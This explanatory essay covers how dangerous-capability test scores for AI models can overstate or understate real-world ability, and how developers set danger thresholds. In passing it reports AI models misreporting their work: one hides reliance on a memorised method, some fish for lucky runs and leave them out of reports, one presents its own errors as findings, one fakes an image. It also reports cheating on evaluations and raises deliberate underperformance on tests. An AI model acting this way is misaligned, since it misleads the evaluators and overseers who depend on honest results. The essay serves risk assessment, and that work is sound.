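# Setting danger thresholds when capability tests may overstate or understate what an AI system can do

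## How a test score becomes a decision about danger

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a power company's network or making a biological weapon. AI developers run these tests on their new models, and government institutes and outside specialists run some too. The results inform decisions about whether a model needs extra safeguards, who may use it, and whether work on it should continue. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of developers' published policies, found that most of them describe levels of ability that would pose severe risk and compare test results with those levels.

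A test score measures how well a model did on a set of tasks under controlled conditions, but a decision about danger depends on the model's real-world ability, meaning what it can achieve outside the test with the people and tools likely to be involved. A score can overstate or understate this ability, and often nobody knows which error is larger.

### From threat to action

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure in four steps. Evaluators work out how a model could cause harm, design "proxy tasks" that stand in for the harmful activity, and try to get the model to do them. If it can, the developer acts, for example by holding back the release. Each step involves choices, which are easier to see in a worked case.

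Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, follow an imaginary decision-maker who must allow or refuse the deployment of an AI system. The threat is that the system could help software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure. This threat is too broad to test, so they narrow it to attacks by an insider, a developer who works for the infrastructure operator. The decision-maker also considers only the coming year and one jurisdiction. If that jurisdiction has no nuclear plants, every scenario involving one can be excluded.

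The next step is to identify the ability that the threat requires. An insider can already program and knows the systems, so help with either adds little. But the insider may lack a way to get from the one machine they can use to more important machines on the same network, which security specialists call lateral movement. Gekker and colleagues advise evaluators to look for bottlenecks of this kind. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that the bottleneck depends on the actor. A state laboratory may already have the staff, money and materials that a novice lacks, so the same model would leave the novice much further from causing harm. For this reason, evaluators often try to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it.

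Someone must then set the danger line, the level of real-world ability above which the benefits of stronger safeguards outweigh their drawbacks. For the insider, Gekker and colleagues suggest the ability to write malicious code that moves through a network and has a high probability of evading standard security products. A model is below the line if basic security software would catch its code. Developers also tend to define their lines in words. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, places one line in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage.

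A capability threshold is a limit on what a model can do before extra safety measures become necessary. A risk threshold is a limit on the harm itself, stated as a likelihood and a severity. Under the US aviation standard, for example, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to apply, because estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable. Risk depends on what a model can do, how many people want to misuse it, and the state of society's defences. The paper recommends that companies use risk thresholds to help set their capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when they make decisions.

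Some later work tries to estimate risk more directly. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) links scores on hacking benchmarks to the separate steps of a cyberattack. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes feeding test results into Bayesian networks, which model how the probability of one event depends on others. Both methods use test scores, so an error in a score carries over into the risk estimate.

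Evaluators cannot ask a novice to build a weapon and see what happens, hence the proxy tests. In September 2026 Anthropic published results for its model Claude Mythos 5.1 that show what this looks like in practice. Three kinds of automated test bore on the danger line for people with a basic technical background:

- Two long virology tasks, on which Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87.
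- A multiple-choice virology test with images, on which human experts average 0.221. The model scored 0.58.
- A test of designing DNA fragments that get past the screening of the companies that make DNA to order. The model met every criterion for one pathogen out of ten, and even Anthropic's "low concern" level requires all ten.

Anthropic concluded from these results, and from the reports of human experts who probed the model, that the model "may cross" the threshold. It applied the safeguards meant for models that do, as it had for earlier models.

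Somebody chose the 0.80 in that list, and it is not the danger line converted into test points. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it cannot yet give much detail in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. The cutoff score here is the score at which the decision-maker acts, and it need not equal the danger line. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) explicitly separates the two. Its "critical capability levels" are danger lines, and its "alert thresholds" warn that a model may reach such a level before the next full assessment. Google calls the gap a "safety buffer", which allows for growth in ability between assessments. A safety margin, the distance from the danger line down to a lower cutoff score, can also allow for error in the test.

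There is a good case for setting the cutoff early, wherever it goes. Gekker and colleagues want experts to argue about a threshold while they design the evaluation and, once the results are in, to agree easily on whether a model has crossed it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly recommends a threshold specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. Koessler and colleagues give a less technical reason, which is that companies have strong incentives to decide in hindsight that a risk was acceptable.

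Finally, the developer acts on the result. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before the company deploys it, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well. A developer can also restrict access, as Anthropic did when it launched its model Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and a less capable model answering them instead. It can also stop work. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. After more tests, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, that it believed Astra did meet the Critical level.

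### Noise and bias

If a test and the ability behind it share one scale, a simple equation relates them:

score = real-world ability + bias + noise

Noise is the random part of the difference between a model's score and its ability. A model rarely answers the same way twice, so its score varies a little from run to run. Bias is the systematic part, which is the same on every run. It is positive when the test overstates ability and negative when the test understates it.

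Now suppose evaluators run the test *n* times and take the average:

average score = real-world ability + bias + average noise

If *n* runs are independent and the noise on each has a standard deviation of σ, the noise in their average has a standard deviation of σ/√*n*. With σ at 5 points, averaging 25 runs reduces this to 1 point, and averaging 100 runs reduces it to half a point. Averaging does not reduce bias, just as weighing yourself every day for a month does not correct a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy.

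The error bars on a published score may not account for bias. For the multiple-choice virology test and the DNA test, Anthropic computed 95% confidence intervals from the variation between trials, so the intervals cover only noise. The DNA test is probably biased in both directions. Anthropic warns that the automatic grading may reject some valid approaches, which lowers the score, and may pass some designs that would not work, which raises it. More trials would narrow the interval, but they would not correct either error or show which is larger.

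Tidy, self-contained tasks also tend to bias scores upward, while weak elicitation biases them downward. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and computing budget that evaluators use to bring out a model's full ability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, therefore treats evaluations as a way to detect when a model reaches a threshold only if evaluators do enough elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a low score is reassuring only if a model that fails the proxy task would also fail the dangerous one, and if the evaluators drew out what the model can do. They think developers cannot currently justify many such assumptions well, and that regulators should require them to try.

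Evaluators usually know something about the bias, even if they cannot give a figure. The bias interval is the range of biases consistent with the evidence. When that range includes zero, the direction of the bias is unknown.

### The two errors and who pays for them

A decision-maker who relies on a score can make two errors: a missed danger, which means treating a model as below the danger line when it is above, and a false alarm, which is the reverse.

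The harm from a missed danger falls mostly on people who had no part in the decision. Koessler and colleagues call these harms externalities, meaning harms that fall on individuals, groups and society as a whole. The developer may suffer too, but it would bear far less than the full harm from a successful attack on a hospital network or from an epidemic.

A false alarm burdens the developer first. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives some idea of that burden. The company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold, and estimated that its new monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20% of the model use it monitored. It acted partly because of the evidence about Astra and partly because its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test.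 Astra turned out to be above the danger threshold, so this was not a false alarm, but a false alarm would have required the same measures for much less benefit.

Users also lose out when safeguards are too broad. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company expected its broad block on biology questions to frustrate legitimate users but went ahead because misuse could be catastrophic. A later update cut the number of diverted biology questions by about 85%. The mistaken blocks affected single requests rather than a decision about a whole model, but the trade-off is much the same. Anthropic estimated that holding back the entire model until the filters improved would have delayed its benefits by weeks or months.

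Gekker and colleagues warn that an overly strict test can also do harm over time. If it raises enough false alarms, people may stop trusting it, discount its warnings, and miss a real danger.

A developer that sets its own cutoff has a reason to set it high, because it bears the losses from false alarms directly but shares the harm from missed dangers with everyone else. The losses in the example below are meant to be those of society as a whole, whoever bears them.

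### A running example

In this example, a test scores models from 0 to 100, on the same scale as real-world ability. The numbers are invented and simple enough to work with by hand.

- The danger line is at 50.
- The noise on a single run has a standard deviation of 5 points.
- The bias could be anything from −12 to +12. The evidence does not narrow it further.
- A missed danger costs 9 times as much as a false alarm. If a false alarm costs 1 unit, a missed danger costs 9, and a correct decision costs nothing.

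A model scores 45. To be generous to the evaluators, suppose they ran the test so many times that the noise has all but vanished and 45 is the settled average. The model looks safe, five points under the line. But real-world ability is the score minus the bias, and the bias could take any value in its interval:

| Bias | Real-world ability if the score is 45 | Position relative to the danger line |
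|---|---|---|
| −12 | 57 | above |
| −5 | 50 | on the line |
| 0 | 45 | below |
| +12 | 33 | below |

The model's ability could be anywhere from 33 to 57. If the test understates ability by more than 5 points, the model is over the line, and no number of further runs will show this. For any average score between 38 and 62, more runs can't establish which side of the line the model is on. Outside that range, the average score is enough to decide. A single run is less reliable, because noise alone moves the score by up to 10 points either way about 95% of the time.

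The test might overstate ability by as much as 12 points or understate it by as much as 12, and the evidence favours neither direction, so the midpoint of the bias interval is zero. A decision-maker could reasonably conclude that 45 is still the best available guess and keep the cutoff score at the danger line of 50. This reasoning assumes that the possible errors in one direction offset those in the other.

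## Why tests can overstate real-world ability

Suppose another model scores 58 in the running example, eight points over the danger line. If the test overstates ability by the full 12 points, the model's real-world ability is only 46, and treating it as dangerous would be a false alarm. Tests usually overstate ability because they are simpler than the activity they stand in for, or because the model has already been exposed to the test or something like it. In a few cases, researchers have measured the overstatement by judging high-scoring work by a more realistic standard.

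### Tidy tasks and automatic graders

Most AI benchmarks use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, as Lee explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). A task at work often depends on other tasks and people. Its goal may change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether it went well.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, acknowledges that its software tasks differ from real-world work, and Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes its list of differences. A program scores every task. The model doesn't work with or compete against other agents, it seldom has to ration limited resources, and a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt. The environment also stays the same unless the model changes it.

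Take the insider who wants to get from one machine to others on a power company's network. A model can try one route after another on a practice network until something works, but on the real network the first failed attempt might alert an administrator, who then closes the account. A model could do well on the test and still be of little use to the insider. METR rated its longer tasks for "messiness" on 16 such differences, and no model in that study succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half.

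Comparisons with people can also inflate a result. METR measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long those tasks take people it pays to do them. When METR tried this with problems from its own software, the engineers who maintained the code were 5 to 18 times faster than the paid testers. A "five-hour task" may therefore take a specialist an hour. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing of substance from METR's measurements. That seems too harsh, since a test can overstate every model's ability and still rank the models correctly. But to set a danger threshold, the absolute level must be right as well as the ranking.

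Automatic graders add bias because they check only what their designers thought to check. In coding benchmarks, a model's solution is accepted if it passes a set of software tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of one such benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. In some, the tests checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass. Human reviewers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and AI agents supervised by humans judged it to be the main fault in 4.1%.

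Other tasks in the same benchmark had the opposite fault: good solutions failed because the tests required details that were not in the instructions. As with Anthropic's DNA test, some errors raise the score and others lower it, and people have to check the work to find out which effect is larger.

### What maintainers thought of code that had passed

METR did such a check in March 2026 using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. In the benchmark, a grader runs tests on the code change a model submits, whereas in the actual project a maintainer would decide whether to accept the change.

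METR recruited 4 active maintainers from 3 of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) and asked them to review 296 AI-written changes, much as they would in their normal work. The automatic grader had passed 265 of these. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each change.

Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted in the past. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. If METR had ignored this, it would have blamed the models for strictness that human programmers face too. It therefore adjusted each model's result:

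adjusted acceptance rate = share of the model's changes accepted ÷ 0.68

Roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic grader would not have been accepted into the project. On average, acceptance rates were 34.9 percentage points below the automatic grades. After an adjustment that raises a 34% acceptance rate to 50%, the average gap was 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7 points.

These figures assume that maintainers would have rejected everything the grader rejected. METR checked this on 31 failed changes, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the grader had rejected a valid solution. On this benchmark, the grader was therefore too lenient far more often than it was too strict.

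How much these rejections matter for a danger threshold depends on the maintainers' reasons. Some changes did not fix the problem, some broke other parts of the software, and some worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Rejections of the last kind are weak evidence about danger, because an attacker who needs a program to run once does not care about conventions. Code that doesn't work, however, is useless to an attacker too. METR also tried a looser standard, counting a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. The results were much the same, so objections to minor flaws probably don't explain most of the gap.

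The study covered five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. By December 2026, the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was more than a year old and several generations behind. METR found some evidence that acceptance by maintainers was improving 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic grades, but that evidence largely disappeared when it counted only models that were the best available at release. Nobody can safely infer from the study whether the gap has since grown or shrunk. The models had a single attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better prompting might fix many of the faults.

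### Practice, leaked answers and lucky runs

A developer can raise a model's score by training it on tasks that resemble the test. This usually improves the model's real ability somewhat, but the score rises faster than the ability if the model mostly learns patterns specific to the test. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares this training to coaching a student for the SAT. The problem is probably bigger for hacking tests than for biology tests, because developers train their models on so many coding tasks.

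Leaked answers are a more extreme case. If a test and its solutions are on the public web, they can end up in a model's training data, and the model may recall the solutions. About a third of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplies most of METR's timed tasks, have public solutions. Witkin could identify 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks that METR used for its timings. Of those 35, eleven had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks.

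OpenAI found leaks in SWE-bench Verified too, and decided that the benchmark was no longer a meaningful measure of software ability. METR's maintainers worked on the same benchmark, but their reviews would not have exposed the leaks, because a model that had memorised the original human solution could satisfy both the grader and the maintainer. Any inflation from leaks would therefore come on top of the 24 points.

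Evaluators overestimate a model's ability when they treat a memorised answer as evidence that the model could solve a new problem. Memorised knowledge can still be dangerous. For example, a malicious user can ask for a laboratory technique that the model has memorised from a published paper.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe an experiment in which this distinction made a large difference. Their research group, Epoch AI, tested whether models could invent a new method for training AI. This matters for danger thresholds because some AI companies say that AI able to improve itself could be extremely dangerous. Epoch chose two models that had never seen the paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method recently invented by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, and compared their results with SDPO. It cut the models, GPT-5.6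 Sol and Claude Fable 5, off from the internet and gave each 3,000 hours of processor time to find a method that beat a strong existing one.

Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, and 15% after Owen and Bye adjusted for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. By October 2026, when Epoch was writing up the results, newer models had appeared whose training data probably included the paper. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score, though it still fell short of SDPO. Astra did not mention SDPO in its account of the work, but it had searched the code for that abbreviation and partly rebuilt the method. Owen and Bye attribute most of its score to memory, but someone who saw only the scores would have concluded that Astra was the best at inventing methods.

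The two models that had not seen the paper also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs, which made a good result by chance more likely. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). It mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol left its own out.

Picking the best run turns noise into bias. In the running example, the noise on a single run has a standard deviation of 5 points. The average of ten runs is no higher, on the whole, than the average of one. But if the noise follows a normal distribution, the best of ten runs will be about 1.54 standard deviations too high:

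expected best of ten = real-world ability + bias + 1.54 × 5

The last term is 7.7 points. On a test with no other bias, a model with a real-world ability of 45 would have an expected best score of nearly 53, so it would appear to be over the threshold. But if an attacker could also make ten attempts and tell which one had worked, the best attempt might be the right measure.

### Steps that tests leave out

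Evaluators leave steps that are dangerous, slow or hard to score out of a test, but a person must get through every step to cause harm. Suppose a project has a planning step, which a novice completes half the time, and two hands-on steps, each of which the novice completes 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 4.5%. If an AI model raises success at planning to 90%, a test of planning alone would show a gain of 40 percentage points, but the chance of finishing would rise by only 3.6 points, to 8.1%. That is nearly double, which could matter a great deal if many people try.

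Short tests tend to miss steps such as recovering from mistakes. When Hong, Burnham and Bye gave models some of the everyday work of Epoch's staff, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. Instead of correcting its error, Astra presented the failures as a key finding about those models. Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 met 65% of Epoch's criteria on average, and did better on clearly defined work than on open-ended work, but Epoch would have rejected their work on every task or sent it back for revision. In a later round, Hong tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, and found that none met the standard for employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

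Written biology tests don't measure manual skill. Models already outscore human experts on many of these tests, but growing cells or assembling DNA also takes steady hands and practice. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial run by the nonprofit Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

The trial had 153 participants with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. The researchers taught the participants no techniques other than safety. Participants had to find their own methods and pick the right materials from a list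 that also contained irrelevant ones.

There were five tasks. Three of them formed the core of the trial: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that cannot replicate by itself. Together they stand in for reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

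| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Using pipettes accurately (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row shows the main measure, which the researchers had chosen in advance. Four people with AI finished all three core tasks, compared with five without it. This surprised experts and experienced forecasters, who had predicted that 27% would finish with AI and 12% without.

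This result does not rule out uplift. Only nine people finished, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by three quarters or multiplying them by more than two and a half. The researchers had planned for much higher success rates. They calculated that, with rates this low, a trial of this size would detect a true doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time.

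The researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the model is right, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes 1, which would mean no effect, but the same analysis gives about an 85% probability that AI helped. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

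The AI group also showed signs of greater partial progress. The researchers divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. People who get further in eight weeks might well finish with more time, and someone who wants to build a weapon could keep working past that limit.

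The trial is decent evidence against a very large effect but poor evidence against a modest one. It also hints at what written tests miss. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what to do with your hands. In the DNA task, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials, and a novice may not know enough to spot such errors. An expert might spot them and so get more from the same model. Some of the shortfall may reflect how people used the models, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image.

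Even a laboratory trial can overstate ability by leaving out steps. Participants in this one did not have to obtain the materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one project, all of which a real attacker would have to do. The trial used the best models of mid-2025, which newer ones had overtaken by the time the results came out in February 2026.

### A gap that can narrow within months

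Models have also struggled with open-ended intellectual work, which needs no manual skill. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes two trials in which AI agents took on the central question of an unpublished research paper. They had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the paper's original authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question, a failure that a test of engineering skill would not have detected.

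Yet a low result on realistic work can go out of date quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents can complete real freelance jobs, such as making an animated advertisement or drawing up a floor plan. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the 240 projects come from experienced freelancers, who took a median of 11.5 hours per project. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. Scale Labs scores agents only on the 230 projects it keeps private, which reduces the risk of leaks. The index therefore avoids several common sources of overstatement, although it leaves out physical work and jobs that involve dealing directly with clients.

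When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, far fewer than many other benchmarks would have suggested. In 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a 15.8% success rate for Claude Fable 5. The best rate had risen more than sixfold in less than a year, though part of the rise came from better tools and bigger budgets. Fable 5 still failed on more than four in five projects, but the 2.5% figure had soon become badly outdated as a measure of what agents could do.

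A bias can also grow from one generation of models to the next. Human grading is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its verdicts on four earlier models matched the success rate of about 3% that human graders had found. It then tried the judge on two newer models. GPT-5.5's success rate was 17.9% according to the judge and 6.25% according to human evaluators, and Claude Opus 4.8's was 18.8% and 8.33%. The bias had grown from roughly zero to between 10 and 12 percentage points, even though the judge still ranked the models well. One likely reason is that newer models produce work that looks better than it is. For instance, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, and a judge would have to open the underlying 3D model to notice.

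This makes it risky to measure a bias once and then correct for it. Suppose evaluators in the running example find that the test overstated the ability of last year's models by 12 points, so they raise the cutoff score from 50 to 62. This year's model handles messy work much better, and the test no longer overstates its ability. Its score and its real-world ability are both 60, which is above the original cutoff, but the developer treats it as safe because it scored below 62.

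## Why tests can understate ability, and why the net direction is unknown

In the running example, the first model scored 45, five points under the danger line. Suppose its evaluators gave it too little computing power and left out tools that an attacker would use, which lowered its score by 12 points. If nothing else biased the test, the model's real-world ability is 57, and treating it as safe would be a missed danger.

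### Stopping before the model has finished

Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes, that a model may use on each task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, measured the cap's effect on hacking ability by giving models a set of hacking challenges. It estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model has an 80% chance of completing. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in mid-2026, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

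A token cap cuts off the longest tasks first, because a model needs more tokens for work that would take a person longer. AISI estimates that its simulated attack on a corporate network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a cap below 30 million tokens. The insider who wants to move through a power company's network faces a similarly long task, so a test with a small cap could easily miss a model's ability to help.

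AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written in March 2026 with the testing company Irregular, gives a rule of thumb for the size of the effect. Each doubling of the cap raised the success rate by about the same amount:

success rate ≈ *a* + *b* × log₂(tokens)

Here *b* is the gain per doubling. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens takes a little over four doublings, so if *b* is 2 points, the score rises by nearly 9. The rule describes only the range AISI tested, and it must stop holding at some point because a success rate can't exceed 100%.

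Attackers could afford these budgets. At 50 million tokens, an attempt cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. An attacker may need only one success, whereas evaluators have to pay for repeated attempts at many tasks. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the operator.

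Evaluators sometimes knowingly accept this understatement. AISI acknowledged in May 2026 that its 2.5-million-token cap artificially lowers success rates. It kept the cap because without it the best models solve so many tasks that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

Hacking could be a special case, so McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, also raised the caps on five tests in other fields. They used six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, and compared the scores at the usual cap with those at a larger one:

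| Test | Usual cap (tokens) | Larger cap (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

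The first two gains varied widely, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only twelve problems. The gains on the software tests were small partly because the caps were already high. When AISI started from 1 million tokens instead and went up to 10 million, performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro rose by about 25%. HealthBench scores, by contrast, stopped rising within the usual small cap.

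### Tools, refusals and later improvements

A model in a hacking test usually works through a scaffold, which is software that lets it run programs, read the results and keep notes. A poor scaffold can hide most of what a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test from that year in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model a new scaffold, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% over several attempts. Newer models may depend less on special scaffolds, because developers now train them to work as agents, but Barnett and Thiergart consider that prediction very uncertain.

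Many tests accept only one answer. McFadyen and colleagues let models keep submitting answers and counted a run as successful if any of them was right. This raised scores over the first answer alone by 6.4 points on FrontierMath and 17.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam. But extra attempts help more when whoever is making them can tell which one worked. On Humanity's Last Exam, they added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9.3 points when it was not. A hacker finds out at once whether a stolen password works, while a novice growing a virus may wait days to learn that a step failed. A one-answer rule therefore probably understates ability more in hacking than in laboratory biology.

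Evaluators may also mistake a refusal for inability. If a model declines to write malicious code and the grader marks the task as failed, the score can understate what the model would do for someone who gets around the refusal. *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark for breaking into computer systems, handles this by repeating any run that ends in a refusal. Only 6 of 648 runs in the relevant stages ended that way, so refusals explain almost none of the failures on that benchmark. They could explain many more on a test of a model with stricter safety training.

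A model can also become more capable after its developer has tested it. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) reports that further training for hacking raised the success rate of a small model that anyone can download from 2.0% to 7.7% on one set of challenges, with a single attempt at each. Even if nobody retrains a model, other companies may build tools around it. Righetti, who helped run the Active Site laboratory trial, warns in a post for METR that such tools can take months to appear, so the people in an early trial won't have them.

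Finally, a model that recognises a test could deliberately perform badly on it.

### What a lower bound leaves open

Barnett and Thiergart cite cases like GPT-4 Turbo to argue that tests can establish only a lower bound on ability. Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails might still have succeeded with a better prompt, another tool or more training, and evaluators have no principled way to know when they have tried enough. A model that lacks one part of a skill might even learn that part from a user's instructions.

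OpenAI explains in *GPT-5.6 August Updates* (2026) that it tests models at their maximum reasoning effort to get "an upper bound of capabilities". That setting removes one cause of understatement, but it doesn't account for what a model could do with better scaffolds, further training or repeated attempts.

To assess misuse risk, evaluators need only get more out of the model than attackers could, which is a weaker requirement than finding a true upper bound on its ability. This may be possible if evaluators can retrain the model or use a version without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but perhaps not a hostile state. If someone steals the model, or the developer publishes it for download, attackers can do the same things to it and the evaluators lose their advantage.

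The lower-bound argument is sound as far as it goes, but it concerns the test task:

score ≤ best score the model could get on the same test

Even this can fail if a model has memorised the answers or cheats, and AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. When it does hold, it still doesn't follow that:

score ≤ real-world ability

The code that project maintainers rejected had passed its automatic tests. With better elicitation, the models might have passed more of those tests without producing more code the maintainers would accept. Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge that nobody knows how well ability in one setting carries over to another, and add that a model might do much better in the real world than in a narrow test. Studies of novices doing biology show how much the setting can matter.

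### Biology on a screen and in a laboratory

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured uplift on work that people can do entirely at a computer. The novices had little or no experience with complex biology experiments. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy. They answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, using AI on every second task. Another 47 had a scientific or technical background and could program. They typically did one longer coding or design task each, and the researchers assigned each person to work with or without AI.

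Everyone could use the internet, and the longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. People working with AI could consult several leading models from mid-2025 and compare their answers. Across eight benchmarks, AI raised accuracy about 3.4-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues report this as 4.16 times better (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds.

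On a test of solving practical virology problems, novices scored 0.051 without AI and 0.277 with it, while experts using only the internet scored 0.222. On a molecular biology test, the experts scored 0.325 and novices with AI scored 0.253. The best model working alone scored 0.492 there, and models alone also outscored novices with AI on most of the other tests, so the novices were evidently not getting everything they could from the models.

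AI made no clear difference on one benchmark, a long virology design task, where people scored 0.534 with it and 0.582 without it. The researchers suspect this was because they gave every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it. The researchers also tested models alone on this task and scored each refusal as zero. That may understate what a determined user could get, since 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards.

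The study has weaknesses. Ten people produced the written and multiple-choice answers, some participants had tested language models before, and everyone knew whether they were using AI. Still, the effect is large, and it seems hard to reconcile with the Active Site trial, where access to models from the same period did not increase the share of novices who finished the core laboratory tasks.

Both results can be true, mainly because the tasks required different things. A novice can copy a model's answer into a written test, and Zhang and colleagues found that many responses contained text written by a model. In a laboratory, the novice has to understand the answer, notice if it is wrong and carry it out by hand. Hong and colleagues, who ran the trial with Active Site, point out that benchmarks don't show whether novices can get expert-level help from a model or apply it during a long, complicated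 task.

The novices also started from different levels in the computer-based and laboratory work. Without AI, they got only about 5% of the computer-based work right, which left room for accuracy to triple. In the laboratory, 55% succeeded at growing cells using the internet alone, so even a perfect assistant could not have doubled that rate.

Chance may also explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it. The laboratory study's interval for the benefit of AI at a typical task includes a modest benefit but not a 3.4-fold one. Someone who had seen only the computer-based study would probably have expected too much of novices in a laboratory.

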